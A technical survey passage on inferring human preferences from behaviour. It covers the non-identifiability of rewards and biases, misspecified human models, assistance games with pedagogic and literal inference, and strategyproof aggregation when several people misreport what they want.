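If nobody specifies the person's biases, the system might try to infer them from behaviour along with the preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even for a system that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

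We can model a person as a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R), which is all we can observe. For any reward function, there is a planner that would turn it into that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

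Take someone who always clears the desk. These explanations all predict it perfectly:

| What the person wants | How they go about it |
|---|---|
| The shelf mended, more than the desk cleared | They put off jobs whose rewards come later |
| Nothing | They follow a fixed script, whatever they want |
| To do exactly what they do at every moment | They always take the most rewarding action |
| To avoid exactly what they do at every moment | They always take the least rewarding action |

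Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three degenerate. These explanations fit any behaviour, and they are useless to a system meant to help. A fifth kind starts from the correct explanation, but reverses everything the person wants and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

The softmax rule has this problem too. Someone who cares more about the shelf and has a β of −4 would clear the desk, the option they want less, 88% of the time. Someone who cares more about the desk and has a β of 4 would also clear the desk 88% of the time. If the system gave both values of β equal probability, its belief would stay at 0.50 however many choices it observed. The earlier calculations avoided this by assuming that β is never negative, an assumption that the person's choices could not have justified.

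The problem is worse than the one Ng and Russell found, in which many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes most of that ambiguity. Adding environments doesn't help here, because all the explanations make the same predictions in every environment. A wrong answer can also lead to very high regret. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any plan the system follows, there is a reward function under which the plan's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

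They argue that a prior favoring simple explanations also fails, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's own description. The degenerate explanations are hardly longer than that. For example, saying that the person wants nothing and follows a script adds only a few words to the description of the policy.

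A sensible explanation has to contain more because it must specify where the person goes wrong and by how much, for instance how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate and for wine. The policy doesn't determine these details. Judgments about what counts as irrational differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

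The proofs cover only part of this argument. They show that the degenerate explanations are within a few bits of the simplest, but a few bits can matter under a prior that halves with each extra bit. If reversing both the wants and the planner takes 10 extra bits, the reversed explanation starts out about 1,000 times less probable than the original. Simplicity favours the degenerate explanations only if the sensible one is clearly longer. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and support this with examples.

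Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without the formalism. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would ever do, and asks how to extract even a rough account of what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even perfect predictions would only let the system copy the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system must be able to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano considers the model of those mistakes "the main affair".

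He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. By that standard, it should work for choosing between a desk and a shelf.

### Assumptions that can break the tie

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and hope that preferences can be inferred from a small set of them combined with enough data.

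The assumptions can be quite weak. Suppose the system gives a β of 4 a probability of 0.999 and a β of −4 the remaining 0.001. As desk choices accumulate, the probability it gives to "desk matters more" climbs towards 0.999 instead of staying at 0.50. It can't exceed 0.999 because the choices don't test the assumption about β. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they gave zero probability to any rule that a person satisfies less often than would happen by chance.

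Other evidence can help, but it also requires assumptions. Suppose a system assigns probability 0.5 to the person caring more about the shelf, and the person then says "I wish I'd mended the shelf". If the system assumes that someone who cares more about the shelf is twice as likely to say this, the probability rises to 0.67. The factor of two rests on an assumption about how regrets relate to wants, but even a weak relation is enough to break the tie, and evidence from remarks on different occasions can accumulate.

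*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use to a Bayesian system without a *bridging law* that connects preferences to behaviour. The law "People know what they want and pursue it with some noise" is usable but false. A more accurate description is "People have an imperfect idea of what they want and are biased", but it is too vague to compute with. A joint prior over wants and behaviour would serve as both the prior and the law, but writing one down requires the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong say are missing.

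Another option is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations on several similar tasks. Mindermann and Armstrong, who cite an early version as a promising first try, describe a flexible model of the planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the person's systematic errors. The starting point acts as the normative assumption because it makes explanations close to ordinary rationality easier to reach than bizarre ones. The method did only slightly better than assuming plain noise. Chan and colleagues report that Shah's team blamed the learned planner, which was more brittle than exact planning.

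### How much a small modelling error matters

A designer will therefore always have an imperfect model of the person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much errors in this model affect the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's predictions, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true reward weights and the weights that best fit the data. They prove two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging.

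The discouraging theorem covers choices from a continuous range, such as where along a desk to put a lamp. For any set of observed choices and any limit on the modelling error, however small, there is a possible person whose most likely choices are the observed ones and for whom the modelling error stays within that limit in every situation. Yet the squared error in the weights the system infers for that person will be more than half of the largest value possible.

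Suppose the person prefers to put the lamp on the left of the desk but is also oddly fond of a strip at the far right. The strip is so narrow that they rarely put the lamp there, so their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But if the system observes only one choice and it falls in the strip, the system will infer a strong preference for the right.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their proof places the person's quirks exactly at the observed data points, and such data would be unusual even for that person.

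The encouraging theorem gives a limit on the error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between person and model

The average divergence covers only the situations the person encounters and their true specification. Halving this average halves the limit. The theorem requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the weights change, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. The sharper the curve, the more precisely the choices determine the weights.

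Suppose the desk is worth 0.5 more to the person than the shelf, and their β is 3, but the system assumes 4. Over many choices, the system's estimate of this difference will converge to 0.375, a squared error of 0.016. The divergence is 0.017. If the difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, c is 0.28, and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.12, well above the actual error.

Which theorem applies depends on how smoothly choices change with the specification. Under log-concavity, once raising a weight starts to make an option less likely, raising it further can't make the option more likely again. The fondness for the sliver breaks this condition because it appears abruptly at one value of the weights. Ordinary behaviour can break it too, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is the best step when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not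 between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up then supports two separate ranges of the reward, and a small error in the model could shift the best estimate from one to the other.

A short list of candidates has the same weakness. A system with only our two candidates will eventually assign almost all its probability to one of them for someone who picks the desk 51% of the time, and to the other for someone who picks it 49% of the time.

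For particular biases, the researchers also bound the divergence itself. It grows at most in proportion to the person's error about what actions do, or to the gap between the person's discount factor and the one the system assumes. These bounds can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the first bound is 10,000 times the person's error.

Their experiments were more reassuring. In small grids and a spacecraft-landing game, they gave simulated people false beliefs, short-sightedness or incomplete training, and small divergences always came with small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the players' behaviour into the model, the estimate of where each player was trying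 to land improved steadily.

That result is encouraging for gradual improvement, but the test was easy. The system had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' behaviour, which a designer wouldn't have.

These results are compatible with the finding that a wrong model can be worse than no inference, because Hong and colleagues measure how far a single best estimate is from the truth, while the 2021 study measures how much probability the system leaves on the truth. In the example with β at 3 and 4, the estimate of 0.375 is fairly close to 0.5. After 1,000 choices, though, the system's belief would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which puts the true value six standard deviations away. Acting on the estimate may do little harm, but the system would be so overconfident that it would have no reason to ask the person what they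 want.

### People who are still learning what they like

Some mistakes fade with experience. Someone who has just moved into an office may try several desk arrangements before they know which suits them, so their early choices are a poor guide to what they will end up preferring.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assisted version, the person requests an option, the robot sees the request and decides which option to carry out, and only the person observes the reward.

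If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally requests the wrong thing, the robot can carry out the most frequent request so far and will make a limited number of mistakes in total. The same strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning what they like.

Suppose a person knows that their usual desk layout gives them a good day half the time. A new layout would give them a good day 70% of the time. They try it, but return permanently to the old one as soon as the new layout's bad days outnumber its good ones. About 43% of such people will eventually give up on the better layout, most of them after a bad first day. For those who give up, a robot that copies their most frequent request will keep the old layout forever, and a system that treats their choices as noisy but informed will assign an ever higher probability to their preferring it.

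A robot can do better by exploring on the person's behalf. It tries every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise carries out the person's most frequent request. The trials correct for the person's early bad luck. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of time spent on worse options falls towards zero if the person asks most often for whichever option has gone best so far.

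People who learn badly can be the easiest to help. Some people simply repeat an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. In the desk example, someone with this habit would spend three days in eight on the worse layout, however long they continued. But a robot that knows about the habit can tell from each request whether the previous day's result was good, so it can do as well as if it had observed the rewards itself. The proof assumes that results are only good or bad and that the person follows the habit exactly, which few people would.

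In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a person learn but can't intervene. They first assume only that the average reward the person loses through poor choices falls towards zero over time. The observer can then predict the person's favourite option about as well as the person can find it, by guessing that the most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

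The observer can't learn how strong the preferences are. Someone who picks the desk every day from the start may care about nothing else, or may like both jobs equally and have settled on one. Both are good learners, and no method can tell them apart. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the desk becomes harder to clear, the first person will still want it done, while the second would be just as happy with the shelf.

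Abdel Sadek and colleagues get stronger results by assuming that the person follows the softmax rule throughout, using estimates of the rewards that improve with experience. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and works backwards to the rewards that would produce those shares. With two options,

difference in value = ln(share of first option ÷ share of second option) ÷ β

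Suppose the desk is worth 0.5 more to someone with a β of 4, but they choose at random 20 times before they find this out. After 100 choices, they will have picked the desk about 80% of the time, so the observer estimates the difference in value as 0.35. After 1,000 choices, the estimate rises to 0.48 because the later choices gradually outweigh the early ones. If the total error in the person's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also tends towards zero.

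The guarantee weakens when the person rarely picks some option, and it applies only after they have tried every option. The observer must also know β, and the person must keep making softmax mistakes even after they have learned everything. Similar guarantees for other measures of error are still only conjectured. The results are mathematical and use no data from people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that perfect softmax behaviour is itself unrealistic, since a person would need to know every option's exact value to make mistakes in the right proportions.

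## Choices made to teach the system

So far, this report has assumed that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows a system is learning from them may choose differently. They might lift the jigsaw off the desk with exaggerated care so that a robot notices it, or leave the desk alone because they expect the robot to clear it.

An observer who uses *literal inference* assumes that the person chose only to get the task done. An observer who uses *pragmatic inference* assumes that the person also chose to inform them. In this section the person wants the system to learn the truth. (People who misreport what they want for their own gain raise a different problem.)

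### How people teach by demonstration

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study that first appeared in 2016, model a teacher who picks demonstrations by how well they would inform a literal observer:

P(demonstration | s) ∝ (the observer's belief in s after seeing the demonstration)^α

Suppose two routes lead to the same goal. One would leave the observer's belief in that goal at 0.5, and the other would raise it to 0.9. The teacher takes the clearer route 64% of the time when α is 1 and 99.7% of the time when α is 10.

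In the first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half were paid for reaching the right goal, and half for how well a partner did after watching them. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference between the groups, the teaching group took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were only doing the task walked straight to the goal. People who were teaching detoured over safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. A standard algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching group, even though it used literal inference, which does not account for teaching.

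### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this situation as what is now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, and the robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions. The robot aims to maximise the person's reward, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it will fetch coffee for them rather than try to get coffee for itself.

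The person has a reason to teach the robot even though no rule of the game requires it. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, a robot that knows more about the objective is more helpful.

In one example, a person chooses to make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

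Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this choice literally would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. When both play as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

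A person can sometimes teach a robot better by departing from the best behaviour, even when the robot expects to see the best behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated demonstrations for 500 random reward functions on a grid. The robot had lower regret after demonstrations designed to inform it than after demonstrations of the best behaviour.

### What the person expects the system to do

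In an assistance game, the value of a person's action depends on how the system will respond, so the likelihood does too:

P(action | s, system's plan) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under s, given that plan)

Suppose a robot can clear the desk but can't mend the shelf, and the person expects it to clear the desk if they don't. If the person mends the shelf, both jobs get done, which is worth 1.5 under either candidate. If the person clears the desk, the shelf stays broken, and the result is worth 1 if the desk matters more and 0.5 if the shelf does.

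With β at 4, the person mends the shelf 88% of the time if the desk matters more and 98% of the time if the shelf does. Seeing them mend it raises the probability that the shelf matters more from 0.50 to only 0.53. If the system's model left out the robot, the probability would rise to 0.88.

This creates a circular dependency, because the system's plan depends on what it infers, and its inference depends on what the person expects it to do. Earlier methods searched over every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With five actions and four goals, there are 625 such rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this search by planning backwards from the end of the task. At each step, the method has already worked out how the robot would respond later, so it can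 calculate the person's action directly. On a cooking task with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The method also allows for people who make softmax errors.

In one of the solutions, the person wants either soup or a sandwich, and the robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but any ingredient the person could add might also suggest soup. The robot knows that someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so it can infer from the waiting that the person wants a sandwich.

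In these simulations, the pair always made the right dish when the person taught and the robot expected it. They failed up to half the time when the person ignored the robot and the robot used literal inference. In a test with four recipes, robots that expected teaching succeeded more than 90% of the time with simulated people who taught, but about 70% with perfectly rational people who didn't and about 40% with error-prone people who didn't. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with real people, which they describe as very preliminary.

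### The ceiling on literal inference

Literal inference has a limit that more careful behaviour by the person cannot remove. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider an action that is optimal for two goals. Suppose k actions are optimal under the true goal and m are optimal under the other, and a perfectly rational person picks evenly among them. If the prior on the true goal is b, then after the shared action

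belief in the true goal = m × b ÷ (m × b + k × (1 − b))

This is always below 1. If k and m are equal, the belief doesn't change at all.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall L needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, so k is 1. Someone who wants the L can start at the side or on top, so m is 2.

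Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's prior on it is 0.2. The person places a block at the side. That choice has probability 1 if they want the wide shape and 0.5 if they want the L, so the robot's probability for the wide shape rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. The L is still more probable, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot finishes the L by placing one at the side. The person gets the L either way, as they would with any prior on the wide shape below 1/3.

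The example leaves out unusual actions, such as putting a block down far away. Lazarski and Fisac argue that a robot would typically lose confidence and stop if it saw one. A real person could also say "no" or knock the block off, so the result shows only that ordinary building moves can't correct the robot.

### Four levels of reasoning

The pragmatic robot resolves the ambiguity by imagining three simpler players in turn:

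1. A person who works alone and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot that assumes it is watching that person.
3. A teaching person who anticipates how the literal robot will respond.
4. The pragmatic robot itself, which assumes it is watching the teaching person.

In the block example, each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each misplaced one loses 1. The imagined literal robot follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The table shows what the teacher expects from each move when the prior on the wide shape is 0.2.

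| Person's block | Literal robot's next block | Expected points if they want the wide shape | Expected points if they want the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side 34%, top 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | Side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Before, the side block was equally good for someone who wanted the L. Now someone who wants the L does better with the top block, and someone who wants the wide shape does better with the side block. So when the pragmatic robot sees a side block, it concludes that the person wants the wide shape and places the last block at the side.

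The robot's belief reaches 1 only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person teaching has a β of 4, the side block raises the belief from 0.2 to 0.62, which is enough for the robot to build the right shape. A β of 10 raises it to 0.95, but a β of 1 raises it to only 0.31, and the robot still builds the L.

The signal also depends on the imagined literal robot making mistakes. If that robot always made its best move, it would finish the L after either block, and neither kind of person would have a reason to prefer one block over the other. As the robot's assumed β rises, the differences between the person's options shrink exponentially. They still favor the same choices, so a perfectly rational person would act on them, but a real builder might not notice them.

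Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if two conditions hold. First, none of the teaching person's moves can be a best move for more than one goal, so each best move identifies a single goal. Second, after any of these best moves, the pair must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

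The office-supply example fails both conditions, because three actions can't identify every value of θ between 0 and 1, and signaling loses 0.02 in reward at θ = 0.49. When one action is best for several goals, the robot learns only part of what it needs to know. The paper leaves that case for future work.

The tests used the block example with a full range of priors. As the simulated person became more rational, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the predicted ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief approached 1. These calculations confirm the theory, but the tests had no human participants.

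### When nobody is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is safer: reading a teacher literally, or reading someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They prove that the first is never worse, in any game where the person and the robot share a reward. The proof has three steps:

- With a teaching person, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to teaching.
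- With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as one who isn't teaching, because the teaching is designed for that robot.
- With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that person.

In the block example, suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time and everyone is perfectly rational. The table shows how often people get the shape they want.

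| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the L starts with the side block without intending to teach. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people choose blocks to teach it.

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from people. Each robot inferred which of eight reward functions the person had. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. The literal robot did better than the pragmatic robot even when both learned from people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant.

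Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model fitted only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations where people taught 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead. People must also have departed from the model in other ways.

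A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting choices and worse at inferring what caused them. In their constructed example, the better predictor assigns four times the probability to the observed data but a lower probability to the true causes. But the example relies on a false prior, which treats two causes as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. The worse predictor happens to compensate for this error. With the correct prior, the better predictor is also better at inferring the causes.

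The choice of human model matters in larger games as well. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a building task with eight models of the person and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models of a rational or softmax-rational person did worst.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that, even if the model of the person is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. In the block example, someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot could have avoided it by starting with the top block. Someone who wants the wide shape from the literal robot has no such option. This argument is good when people use the same robot often enough to learn how it interprets their choices. It doesn't apply to first-time users or explain why the literal robot did at least as well with real teachers.

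### Helping people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of more pragmatic. One way is to let the person choose the examples. Suppose a lamp has eight possible places along the desk, and people prefer places closer to their favourite. The robot doesn't know which place is best, so the answer to its most informative question rules out four of the eight. A person who wants the lamp at the far left can instead say that the leftmost place is better than the one next to it, which rules out the other seven.

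*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures this advantage in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. A robot that picks its own two-way comparisons gains at most one bit per answer on average, but a teacher who knows the target can convey more. In simulations with 10 to 30 features, ideal teachers needed about 0.8 comparisons per feature to bring the robot's belief close to the truth, while a robot asking its own questions needed about 1.6.

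The teacher also has to know what the robot has already learned. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they repeated material, and the figure rose to 1.1. It fell to about 0.95 when the robot could correct each teacher's understanding of what it knew. To do this, the robot showed a pair of arrangements and stated which one it believed was better, choosing the pair that would correct the most.

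In one study, 101 people taught a simulated robot to set a table, taking turns with a hidden simulated teacher. The robot's final belief was closer to the truth when it made these corrections than when it made no statements or summarised its average belief. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. Participants' own lessons reduced regret slightly more with the corrections than with the summaries, but the difference was not significant.

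### Learning a shared code

The block-building pair can work out a code in advance by reasoning about each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a pair who must develop one through experience. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change from round to round, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which the assistant sees.

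A joint plan specifies the person's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. With ten preferences and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion joint plans. The researchers measure performance by *assistance regret*:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed joint plan in hindsight) − (total reward the pair earned)

They give efficient algorithms for both sides with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The pair's average reward is at least 63% of the best fixed plan's, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero. The total shortfall, or regret, over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan, regret grows no faster than √T, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many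 rounds.

The person's algorithm repeatedly uses past preferences to compute a good plan for both sides, but rarely changes the plan. This stability gives the assistant time to learn from the rewards which response works best after each action. Finding a good plan is feasible because responses have diminishing returns. Adding a response to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the others already satisfy many of the same preferences.

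No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose k sets that together contain as many items as possible. If the person has k signals and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some set of preferences, choosing the best response for each signal is the same as choosing the best k sets. Beating 63% on maximum coverage is known to be NP-hard. This is a worst-case limit, so a particular household's problem may be much easier.

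The guarantee holds only if the person also follows the algorithm, which real people won't do, and if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing how the pair had played, any pair of learners facing three preferences with two signals would lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best plan in hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction under one lasting preference, such as when a robot spends months in the room with the desk and the shelf.

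## Misreported choices, and choices the system influences

People teaching a robot may make odd choices to help it learn what they want. But when several people share a robot and want different things, one of them can gain by misleading it.

Suppose three housemates share a robot that divides its time between desks and shelves. Their ideal shares for the desks are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each of them likes a share less the further it is from their ideal. The robot asks everyone for their ideal and uses the average, 0.4. If the third housemate says 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 0.53, much closer to that housemate's ideal. The other two each lose as much as the third gains.

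If the robot used the median, the same lie would change nothing, because 0.4 would still be the middle answer. The third housemate could move the median only by answering below 0.4, which would move it away from what they want. The median is therefore *strategyproof* here, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Exaggeration and Bayesian inference

Exaggeration also misleads a robot that infers ideals from choices. Suppose the robot offers the third housemate six possible shares, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and considers ideals of 0.6 and 1.0 equally likely. It models the value of a share as minus its distance from the person's ideal, with β = 4. Under this model, a person picks 1.0 with probability 0.56 if their ideal is 1.0 and 0.08 if it is 0.6. If the housemate's ideal is 0.6 but they exaggerate by picking 1.0, one pick raises the robot's probability for the wrong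 ideal from 0.50 to 0.87, and five picks raise it to 0.9999.

The robot could allow for lying by assuming, say, a 30% chance that this housemate always picks 1.0, whatever they want. Its belief that the ideal is 1.0 would then rise to 0.66 after one pick but fall back to 0.53 after five, because a sincere person would pick 1.0 five times in a row only 5% of the time. The robot is no longer fooled, but it has learned almost nothing about what the housemate wants.

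Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that exaggeration pays against a standard softmax method that fits one reward to everyone's demonstrations. The best-fitting reward is the one whose predicted behaviour matches the average features of the demonstrations, so the method works much like the robot that averaged. A strategic person should get as close as possible to

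demonstration = number of people × own ideal − sum of the others' demonstrations

For the third housemate, this is 3 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.2, so 1.0 is the best they can do. A computer can find the best lie quickly even in longer tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent such lies.

Lying doesn't always help, though. In a grid simulation from the earlier paper *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that a person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person wanted something similar, but did better by exaggerating when the other wanted something quite different.

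### The price of strategyproofness

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study systems that learn from people's comparisons between pairs of options. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and their honest answers follow the softmax rule. The system tries to maximise the total reward of all k people.

One of their examples can be adapted to the desk and the shelf. One housemate cares only about the desk and another only about the shelf. The robot can half-finish both jobs, or do three-quarters of the desk and none of the shelf. If both housemates answer honestly, the first plan is worth a total of 1 (0.5 to each) and the second 0.75, so the robot picks the first. Suppose instead that the desk lover pretends to dislike a mended shelf as much as they like a clear desk. The first plan now seems to be worth only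 0.5 in total, so the robot switches to the second, and the desk lover gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A single liar can do far more damage than this. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, there are two options, and everyone else mildly prefers the good one. The liar claims the strongest preference the system allows for a feature that nobody cares about and that the other option has plenty of. The system then chooses that other option, and the total reward falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The example depends on each of the others' preferences being weak, so that one extreme report can outweigh them all.

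Strategyproof methods avoid this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and people may have any preferences, the rule is strategyproof only if it always follows one particular voter. A similar limit applies to rules that use chance.

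Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one person's preferences would pick that person's favourite, which is worth only about 1 in total.

This limit did not apply to the median because each housemate had a single ideal share and liked other shares less the further they were from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction in their *pessimistic median* method. The method estimates each person's weights, with a margin of error, from that person's comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins.

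The method requires that the system can vary each feature independently. Each feature then becomes a separate vote, and exaggerating a weight doesn't help, just as saying 1.0 didn't help with the median. A robot with one hour to divide between the desk and the shelf doesn't meet this condition, because more time on one job means less on the other.

Even when the condition holds, errors in the estimates leave some room for profitable lying. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

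gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √(number of features ÷ comparisons per person)

Here κ is large if the person's comparisons give little information about some policy the system might adopt. Most guarantees for learning from comparisons require good coverage only of the best policy, but this one requires it for every policy, because a lie could steer the system towards any of them.

If everyone answers honestly, the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, provided the comparisons per person grow faster than the square of the number of people. The result also assumes that people's weights are distributed so that the median is close to the average. The two can be far apart in a small household. Suppose two housemates slightly dislike anyone touching the desk, with weights of −0.1 each, and the third badly wants it cleared, with a weight of 1. The median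 is −0.1, so the robot leaves the desk alone, although clearing it would be worth 0.8 in total.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that let people vote on each question the system will face. A vote records only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of that preference has no effect. One such method, random dictatorship, picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's preference. It is strategyproof, but it can lose almost all the achievable value when a few people care a great deal and most people mildly want the opposite.

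Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the value on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed more about how strongly they preferred an option than about which option was better. These results are more encouraging than the worst case, but Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy answers, and the pessimistic median loses its exact guarantee when preferences have to be estimated that way.

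They also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons amounts to random dictatorship if people never slip, each person has the same influence on every question, and the system later faces the same mix of questions. The system must also give answers in proportion to the votes. If people do slip, someone who would honestly pick the desk 88% of the time can gain by picking it every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people can also gain by misreporting when pooling works like a Borda count, which scores each answer by how it ranks against the others.

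*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a weaker property than strategyproofness. It limits each group's gain from manipulation to an amount that depends on the group's share of the population, so a small group can't gain much.

### Making lies costly

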